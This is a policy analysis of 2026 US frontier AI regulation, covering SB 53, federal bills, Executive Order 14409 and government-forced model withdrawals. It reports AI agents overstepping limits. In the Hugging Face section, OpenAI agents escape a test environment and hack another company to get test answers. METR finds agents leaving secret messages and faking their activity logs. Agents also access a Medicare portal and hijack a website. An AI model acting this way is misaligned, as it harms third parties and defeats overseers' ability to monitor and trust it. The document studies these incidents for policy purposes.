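The wording of later laws and bills shows that legislators copied SB 53. The threshold of 10^26 operations is weak evidence of this, since it came from Biden's order, but the definition of a catastrophe is stronger evidence. SB 1047 defined it as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and New York's original bill used harm to 100 people. SB 53 set the thresholds at harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The amended RAISE Act, SB 315, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act all use SB 53's figures. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also finds that the June draft's provisions "closely track" the state laws.

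Some legislation modeled on California's SB 53 is stricter than the original. The FRONTIER Act keeps SB 53's categories of incident but drops the condition that a theft of model weights or a loss of control must have hurt someone, so companies would have to report near misses. Legislators who start from California's text can make a change like this by deleting a few words.

Copying shows where a bill's language came from, but its drafters may have wanted the new power anyway. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at cloud prices, a test much closer to the one in SB 1047 than to anything in SB 53. SB 1047 also included a mandatory shutdown capability. It never became law, so a failed bill can evidently supply language for a later one. Defeating SB 53 would have kept its duties out of force, but others could still have copied its definitions. Executive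 Order 14409, the June 2026 order on voluntary federal testing, did not rely on those definitions. It left the computation threshold for the director of the National Security Agency to decide, according to Crowell & Moring.

The proposals closest to licensing are hard to attribute to SB 53. Hawley and Blumenthal had been proposing licences since 2023, and they introduced their bill on the day Newsom signed SB 53, three months before the law's duties began. The Sanders and Casar bills came later, but their threshold is one-tenth of California's, and they would impose a pause rather than extend reporting.

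The six sponsors of the FRONTIER Act did not present it as building on SB 53. None mentions SB 53 by name in the statements collected in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Several talk about advancing capabilities. Representative Erin Houchin cites that week's news that an AI system "broke out of its own developer's testing environment", a reference to the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. Representative Suhas Subramanyam calls the bill "only the first step", which fits slippery-slope concerns about AI regulation.

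News reports tied the AI Kill Switch Act to the same incident. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that the bill came days after OpenAI's disclosure. But the printed text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role. The Obernolte and Trahan draft was even older. The hack gave both bills publicity and urgency, but the decision to write them must have had earlier causes.

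The kill switch bill might not have covered the hack, because it excludes incidents in structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. The breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. SB 53 probably did not require a report either, because nobody was hurt. The hack did more than any other incident to put AI safety on the agenda in 2026, and Congress learned of it without a mandatory report.

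State laws did influence the federal bills, by creating demand for a single national standard. Obernolte's office presents a uniform standard as a way "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations", and Representative Scott Peters gave the same reason for supporting the bill. Companies that want one national rulebook have to offer something in return, and the sponsors included licensed verifiers and a federal power to suspend models in the July bill. SB 53 is only a small part of the patchwork, since a trade association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone. But the preemption clause is aimed at SB 53 and its two successors, so those laws were part of what the sponsors were bargaining over. A disclosure law may have helped produce a stricter federal proposal, because some of its opponents were willing to accept tougher rules in exchange for preempting it.

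## How federal approval of model releases arrived in 2026

While Congress was considering bills that would let officials suspend a model, the Trump administration began to intervene in releases itself. In June 2026, it used existing powers and informal requests to force Anthropic to withdraw two models and to ask OpenAI to hold back another. The administration had spent the previous year trying to weaken state AI laws.

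### Claude Mythos Preview and Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Amodei cited in June when he called for binding rules. The company said it could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and offered it to trusted partners for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

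The announcement alarmed officials in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the FDA approves medicines. OpenAI soon previewed GPT-5.5 Cyber, which had abilities similar to those of Mythos, to selected companies and agencies, so officials could no longer treat Mythos as an exception.

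The White House planned to sign an order on May 21 but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks had warned Trump that voluntary review would turn into licensing, while Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's own movement had urged him days earlier to make testing mandatory.

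Trump signed the revised order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

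The 30 days come before the model's release to those partners, not its public release. The order sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered, or for officials and developers to agree on partners. A company that followed every step could therefore wait much longer than 30 days to release a model publicly.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 leaves intact every power that agencies already have by law. Section 5 also states that the order gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government, so a company couldn't use the disclaimer alone to stop officials from running a licensing system.

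Frazier and Rozenshtein quoted the disclaimer from a leaked draft a week before the signing, although Just Security described it as an addition to the signed version. So the draft that Sacks warned about apparently contained the same ban on licensing that he later cited as reassurance.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

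The department was using export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology away from other countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Biden's short-lived export rule had restricted only the transfer of weights when it came to models. The June directive applied even to a foreigner using the model from an office in Chicago.

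In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic traced that evidence to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the test on other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

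Anthropic had an interest in making the finding look minor, but it also reported that government researchers at CAISI had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the Commerce Department took the model off the market even though another part rated its defences highly. Officials may have worried more about later jailbreaks than about this one. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

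Anthropic had also spent the weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, but this cooperation did not protect the company after the release.

The department relented in two stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fortune (2026) noted that its letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement in exchange for security commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

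Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after nineteen days.

### OpenAI's wait for GPT-5.6

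Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the model to a small set of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before releasing it. Citing an unnamed source, Axios wrote that Lutnick discussed the model with Altman and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it.

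OpenAI began a preview on June 26 with about 20 companies. Accounts differ on whether the government approved these companies or was only told who they were. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) stated only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, and Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that customers had to get government clearance first.

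OpenAI had concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its own safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs but did not build a complete working attack on its own. Under SB 53, the company's framework would have governed the release decision, and nothing OpenAI published about the decision suggests that the framework required a wait. The government wanted more caution, and OpenAI complied but wrote that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

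A source told Axios on July 7 that the administration had given OpenAI a green light after further testing by CAISI. In the same report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders, and Altman said the company had made many changes during its talks with officials. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

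### The unpublished framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the voluntary framework, and officials finished it by the order's August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials then decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported on August 4 that only a select group of companies would know the details. The order requires the cyber test to be classified, but the framework itself is not classified, according to The Next Web. The White House had still not released the framework as of October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

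Sources described part of the framework to Axios for its August *Scoop* (2026). They said a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework exempts open models, which nobody can recall after a mistake, so a company could avoid review by publishing its model's weights.

The companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but smaller developers still didn't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were, according to Fortune (2026). Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains that this pushes them to take part, because a developer can't find out whether its model is covered without approaching the government, and early access is valuable to the companies that officials help to select. Reddy thinks developers are unlikely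 to ignore the scheme after what happened in June.

The government didn't need this much secrecy to protect the test. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have long used simple, public thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. The government could similarly publish the level of computation or capability at which it wants to examine a model.

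### Whether this amounts to licensing

On June 26, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had set up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. In August, the left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It conceded that no single step had created such a system but argued that the steps together had.

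Before the export controls, CSIS called the order "light-touch" and doubted that it would change much in practice, because five large developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) saw the same order as a shift toward hands-on oversight. CSIS was right about the text, which gives officials no new power over developers, but it did not foresee that the administration would use its existing power to impose export controls ten days later.

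The table separates what the law required from what the companies did.

| Step in 2026 | Was it binding? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | No | Companies could choose to take part |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 12 | Yes | Withdrew models it had already released |
| Request to OpenAI, June | No | Limited its release for thirteen days |
| August framework | No | The companies at the White House meeting agreed to it |

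The release of GPT-5.6 is a clear case of de facto licensing. OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied, although no law required it to. The Fable case is closer to a product recall, since Anthropic released the model without first getting permission and had to withdraw it afterwards. Once the controls were in place, Anthropic needed an actual licence to serve foreign users.

The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer. A company that had just seen a rival lose its best model for two weeks would be more reluctant to refuse a government request. The threat probably affected OpenAI, but it may not have been decisive. Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

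The evidence that this has become a lasting system is weaker. One company's thirteen-day wait shows that the government can obtain de facto power to approve a release, but not that it will demand approval for every major release. Publishing the framework would let outsiders compare what companies are asked to do with what they do. It would also make the White House's statement that participation is voluntary easier to believe.

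### What brought federal approval about

There is little sign that any state transparency law contributed to federal approval. Only California's SB 53 was in force, and none of Anthropic's April announcement, the Amazon report or OpenAI's briefings to officials depended on a filing under it. The executive order doesn't use SB 53's definitions, and the export-control powers were much older than the state laws.

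Anthropic would have had to disclose a lot even if California had never regulated AI, because it could hardly have recruited partners to fix software flaws without telling them what Mythos Preview could do.

Anthropic's own disclosure did matter. CSIS traces the executive order to Mythos, and the emergency meeting with financial executives took place when Anthropic first previewed the model. Opponents of licensing could argue, with some truth, that publishing evidence of danger leads to licensing whether or not a law requires publication. But silence would probably only have delayed the reaction, because OpenAI was developing similar capabilities and both companies had agreed to let the government test their models. And if the danger was real, officials needed to know about it, even if they then responded badly.

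These events therefore count against the strong form of the slippery-slope objection, which holds that defeating transparency laws prevents licensing. The federal government adopted something close to approval after a sudden jump in AI capabilities, under a president who had campaigned against AI regulation. Lutnick would have had the same powers even if Newsom had also vetoed SB 53. The events don't rule out the weaker form, that a state reporting law could make a later licensing law somewhat easier to pass. But if a large enough shock leads to federal approval regardless of what states have done, state laws have less effect on whether licensing happens.

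Sacks's warning about voluntary federal testing has held up much better. Within weeks of the order, OpenAI was delaying a release while the government tested its model. OpenAI described the delay as a temporary step while it worked with the administration on the order's framework, so the order was part of the context for the government's request, but probably not the only cause. Mythos had alarmed the same officials before the order, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the suspension of Anthropic's model as a separate approach from the order's voluntary one.

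Voluntary federal schemes don't always become mandatory. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) compares two. In 2014 the government published a voluntary cybersecurity framework. Auditors of federal agencies reorganised their checks around it in 2016, and in 2017 an executive order required those agencies to use it. It then spread through government contracts, and several states gave companies that followed it a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. The framework is still voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure. President Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights of 2012 was also voluntary. He wanted Congress to make it law, but a draft bill in 2015 found no sponsors.

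Liu attributes the difference to leverage. The government controlled its agencies' budgets and could set terms for its contractors, but it had no similar leverage over Facebook or Google. AI developers want federal contracts, so by this reasoning a voluntary AI framework is more likely to become binding than the privacy one was. The export controls gave the government a second and much quicker source of leverage. Two cases can't show how often voluntary schemes become binding, but the government's leverage is a better guide than whether a scheme is called voluntary.

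### Settled rules or no official role

Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted in May that opponents of the executive order would end up with something worse. They argued that without an orderly process, a White House under pressure would improvise after the next scare, which they called "a recipe for overreach". Seventeen days later the Commerce Department gave Anthropic its abrupt order, without written details of the concern. By June 18 Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) had described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions without clear rules.

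The prediction was good, but it doesn't prove that the order would have prevented the problem. Trump had signed the order by then, but officials were still writing the framework, which they kept secret when they finished it.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) makes the opposing argument. Kristian Stout, the center's director of innovation policy, praised the order for rejecting mandatory licensing but warned that a review based on classified tests was "exactly the sort of thing that can grow teeth later". A future administration might use it to pressure developers over lawful content or draw them into surveillance. He pointed to the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of strong encryption and proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that authorities could unlock. He believes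 such measures can protect incumbents and slow innovation long before anyone admits it.

Stout also doubted that each new model brings a sudden leap in cyber risk. If capabilities improve gradually, reviewing every release improves security less and may create a bottleneck that only rich companies can get through. Anthropic's finding that much weaker models could repeat the Fable demonstration fits this view, at least for that jailbreak, but the alarm over Mythos Preview in April fits it less well.

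Both episodes somewhat support the idea that giving the government an official role invites control. OpenAI was already talking to the government and showing it the model, which made it easy for officials to ask for a delay. But keeping the government out of AI testing would not have protected Anthropic, because the Commerce Department needed only its export powers and a report from another company. Opponents of regulation who can block a testing scheme would still struggle to take away powers that presidents use against foreign adversaries.

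The case for settled rules is therefore stronger, provided the rules bind officials as well as companies. Anthropic asked for this when it withdrew Fable, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Part of the problem is that governments have no agreed technical standard for judging when a jailbreak justifies action. Anthropic and several other companies have started to draft one that would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A low score on all four would have made the June 12 order difficult to defend.

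The FRONTIER Act could leave the government's existing powers in place. If it passed, a future commerce secretary might avoid its procedure for suspending models by claiming to be concerned about foreign access. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review to apply to any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used". In return, it would accept a temporary federal power to restrict models.

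People who fear licensing may find that a bad bargain, since it would write into law a power they want no government to have. But without it, the center says, officials working under secret rules could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. This is a hypothetical, and nobody has shown that it happened, but the public would have no way to find out while the list of partners stays secret.

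## Whether transparency achieves enough in the time available

The Commerce Department moved against Fable 5 three days after its release, using powers much older than SB 53. A transparency law works more slowly, because much of its value lies in showing later legislators what rules they need. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that legislators who respond too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public open to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, which requires that the disclosures contain useful information and that legislators have enough time to use it.

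Some of the report's contributors have ties to the law. Singer co-wrote the 2025 California report that first proposed the approach, and three others have since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI. The contributors call SB 53 a "critical first step". But they also want the state to get better information about serious incidents and to strengthen outside evaluation, and the law's first year gives them good reason to want both.

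### SB 53's first year

Much of what SB 53 makes companies publish is not new. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page where developers file their reports, says that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice.

The frameworks are still fairly unspecific about how much risk a company will accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that they typically set no numerical limit on risk, unlike safety rules in aviation and nuclear power. Such a limit might be a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills 50 people. A framework is more likely to name a capability that would trigger extra safeguards. An outsider can ask whether the company added those safeguards, but can't tell how much risk it was willing to accept.

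Publication might still improve the frameworks over time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites research suggesting that developers often respond to public assessments, especially when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. But KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute has warned that many frontier companies are quietly walking back their safety commitments. As Anthropic had hoped, SB 53 stops large developers from withdrawing their frameworks, but it does much less to stop them from weakening the commitments in those frameworks.

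The best-known accusation under the law concerns OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to Fortune, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the model had reached that level of risk and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place first. OpenAI rejects this. Midas could make the accusation only because the framework tied a particular safeguard to a particular level of risk, and there would have been little to accuse OpenAI of if it had promised only "appropriate measures".

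Nobody has a routine way to settle such disputes. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in a paper on auditing frontier AI, write that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. The *International AI Safety Report* also found few outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because there were no standardised audits.

The public doesn't know how many incidents developers have reported, because reports go to the Office of Emergency Services through a confidential portal and the office's first annual summary isn't due until 2027. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the summary must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. It must also be anonymous, which is difficult when the law's main duties apply to only a handful of companies.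 For example, anyone who read that a company's agents had broken into a platform for sharing AI models would know the company was OpenAI. Officials may have to remove so much detail that the summary contains little more than the number of incidents.

A low count would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious had happened, that the definition left out what did happen, or that companies had failed to report. In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, told a hearing that "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. If she can't tell, voters and customers are unlikely to be able to. She also said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds for an incident report when legislators passed it.

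Fines would be easier to notice, because the Attorney General has to go to court for them. No fine under SB 53 has come to light. Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena on September 30, but only after the Hugging Face attack had become public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that in the resulting suit he seeks $2,500 per defendant for each unfair-competition violation. SB 53's maximum fine is 400 times that amount. The court orders he is seeking could affect OpenAI far more than either sum.

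Evidence on the cost of compliance is mostly indirect. SB 53 asks large developers for summaries of risk assessments that many of them already carried out, and Anthropic had the staff to write a separate compliance framework. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the act as a law that OpenAI once fought, yet in August the company asked California to strengthen it. A company doesn't usually ask to strengthen a law that it finds ruinous. It might do so if the law hurt its rivals more, as David Sacks would suspect, but SB 53 exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from most of its duties. The cost could be more serious for a company just above that threshold, with a much smaller legal department than OpenAI's.

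### The Hugging Face attack as a test

Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the intrusion came from its own agents. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally, with the usual safety filters switched off, in an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents found a way out and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to the test.

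In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) asked whether OpenAI had to report this under any of the three state laws, which define a critical safety incident identically. Because nobody was hurt and financial damage was limited, only the category for models that deceive their developers could apply, and they doubted that the attack met all of its conditions. The agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, without deceiving OpenAI. Any deception arguably met the condition of happening outside a test designed to provoke it, since OpenAI was testing for hacking skills. A materially increased risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to show, because the attack fell far short of the mass harm that the laws are meant to prevent.

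Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, reached a similar conclusion, telling legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Some of the strongest evidence of deception came out only in late August, when the research nonprofit METR reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes deception much easier to show, but the increased risk of catastrophe would still be in doubt. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk until they have the information a report is meant to provide.

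OpenAI might have filed a confidential report anyway, and the public would not know. But California officials could have read about OpenAI's role in its public announcement on July 21, and SB 53 would not have required the company to tell them sooner. Even if OpenAI had discovered its role on July 16, it would have had until July 31 to report it. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, the report would have been due by July 19.

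A wider definition of a reportable incident could have made more difference than a shorter deadline. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity amounted to a loss of control, and if SB 53 covered near misses, the state would have received a report by the middle of June, weeks before the attack. The state might not have been able to do much with that report. Arnold and Llerena note that existing laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary, and the Office of Emergency Services has no power to stop a test.

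An OpenAI agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal fits the definition even less well. The law's rule on unauthorised access covers only model weights. A large leak of patients' records would count only if it led to injury or to losses of more than a billion dollars. The California Attorney General's Office knew of such cases by November 16 at the latest, because its complaint mentions foreign government databases that store sensitive health information. Reuters revealed months later that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the law also failed to cover.

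The Office of Emergency Services defended the law's limits to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible, as a state office doesn't need to hear about every stolen password. But legislators surely had in mind something close to a developer losing control of hundreds of agents that then attack another company.

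### Whether disclosure changed what companies do

OpenAI changed its behaviour after the attack became public. It said it was isolating its test environments more strictly, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had also paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls. In September, OpenAI adopted a policy of disclosing such incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

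These changes suggest that publicity works, but it came from Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's own account. A company that discloses voluntarily can also choose what to leave out. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two figures may not cover quite the same kinds of incident, and no court has examined them yet. If they are comparable, the public knew about roughly a third of the cases. Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

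OpenAI also set the terms on which outsiders could investigate. It limited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded, and they learned a great deal about the agents but much less about the company.

Official demands for information seem to have produced less than one might expect. After the breach, 15 states pressed OpenAI for answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with his office and would continue to, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).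 Whoever is right, Bonta was still arguing with the company about basic facts four months after the attack, even though he had issued subpoenas. A law that listed what an incident report had to contain would have left less to argue about.

OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 would address only part of this. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company as asking for stronger cybersecurity throughout development and mandatory monitoring of models in training or testing, to catch conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. Both measures would help OpenAI notice a breakout sooner, but the law would still need to require developers to tell the state what the monitoring found.

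### How long the next law would take

California put SB 53 into effect unusually quickly. The table counts from the month each legislature passed its bill, so it leaves out the time before that.

| Law | Passed | Signed | Main duties begin | Time from passage to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | September 2025 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Less than 4 months |
| RAISE Act | June 2025 | December 19, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | 18 to 19 months |
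| SB 315 | May 2026 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2028 | 19 to 20 months |

SB 53, introduced in January 2025, took about 12 months to take effect, and the RAISE Act, introduced in March 2025, will have taken about 22. Some of the delay is needed because New York has to set up an office and Illinois needs auditors who know how to assess an AI company. An early draft of SB 53 also required annual audits, but only from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Illinois evidently thought audits could start two years earlier.

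A law may not work from the day it takes effect. The Institute for Security and Technology gives the example of a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report.

California is already preparing to strengthen its transparency law. On November 18 Newsom published recommendations from a panel of four experts he appointed after the summer's cyberattacks. The panel wants to cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and widen the range of incidents covered. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the proposals would also let officials order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous system if the company refused to act. Random Lengths News' *California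 Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent tests throughout training and deployment, and be able to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

The panel would license auditors rather than models. Its proposals would amount to licensing models only if a company had to pass one of the tests before training or releasing one, and it is unclear from the summaries whether it would.

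Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7. A California bill passed by autumn 2027 would normally take effect the following January 1, so most of the new duties would probably begin in January 2028, two years after SB 53's. A two-thirds vote in each chamber could make an urgent bill effective immediately. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reports and shutdown powers. A governor can also save some time without new legislation. In September, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on those who check AI models, and ordered state agencies to put them into effect sooner than planned.

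All of this, including the panel's recommendations, came before the state published its first annual summary of incidents under SB 53. The panel was responding to attacks that the law didn't cover. In its first year the law did little to ease the dilemma that Singer and colleagues describe, though the 2027 summary could still influence the bills while legislators debate them.

A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would "very roughly" have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That estimate is hard to test, but it seems plausible for audits and shutdown powers, which were in the vetoed bill and which California is only now taking up again. How much those two years matter depends on when powerful AI arrives.

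### When powerful AI might arrive

Forecasts differ partly because people are forecasting different things. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help, and when every occupation would become fully automatable. The two questions sound almost the same, but the typical answers were nearly 70 years apart. The table lists both answers alongside two shorter forecasts from groups that campaign for stricter controls.

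| Forecast | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | Superintelligence, unless governments delay it | 2030 |
| Barnett and Scher of MIRI | AI smarter than the smartest humans | Possibly the 2020s or 2030s |
| Grace and colleagues, first question | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 10 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, second question | Every occupation is fully automatable | 50 percent chance by 2116 |

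The survey is three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since. Its respondents also put the 50 percent date for the first question 13 years earlier than respondents to a similar survey had a year before. Researchers would probably give earlier dates today. The groups behind the short forecasts have thought about the question for much longer than most survey respondents, but they also attract people who already believe that danger is close. Comparing 2030 with 2047 helps show how much the policy argument depends on timing, whichever date is nearer the truth.

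### If powerful AI arrives around 2030

Suppose each round of legislation takes two years, as it probably will in California between SB 53 and its successor. There is then time for one full round and half of another between January 2027 and January 2030. Illinois's first audits would take place in 2028, so legislators might have only one year of results when they wrote their last law before the deadline, and none if the deadline were 2028 instead of 2030.

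This greatly strengthens the complaint that transparency laws are too weak. Most of the case for starting with transparency depends on a second law that uses the information gathered under the first, and here the second law might never come, or might come with almost no evidence behind it. Disclosure would still have some value, because employees could report dangers and prosecutors could hold companies to their promises. But the information would be most useful to officials who already had the power to act, such as those at the Commerce Department. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict how officials can share what companies report about their internal use of AI models. With only three years left, allowing a state to pass those reports to federal testers might achieve more than requiring another report.

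A short timeline also makes a badly designed approval system more dangerous. If Congress created an agency in 2027 and it took two years to hire experts and develop tests, the agency would open in 2029. Its staff would then have to judge the most consequential models anyone had built, without having practised on less important ones. They might approve a dangerous model or hold back one that people needed for defence. The government has already made something like the second mistake. When the Commerce Department cut off Mythos 5 in June, people who were using it to find and fix security flaws lost access for two weeks. A legislature can usually repair a bad law after a few years, but on this forecast the law would be in force during the years that mattered most.

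Safety advocates can reply that the two kinds of mistake aren't equally bad. If an agency wrongly delays a safe model for 90 days, society loses 90 days of its benefits, but it might lose everything if nobody stops a model that escapes human control. This argument is strong if the risk of catastrophe is substantial and the agency's tests are better than chance. It is weaker if a delay merely lets a less careful developer in another country take the lead.

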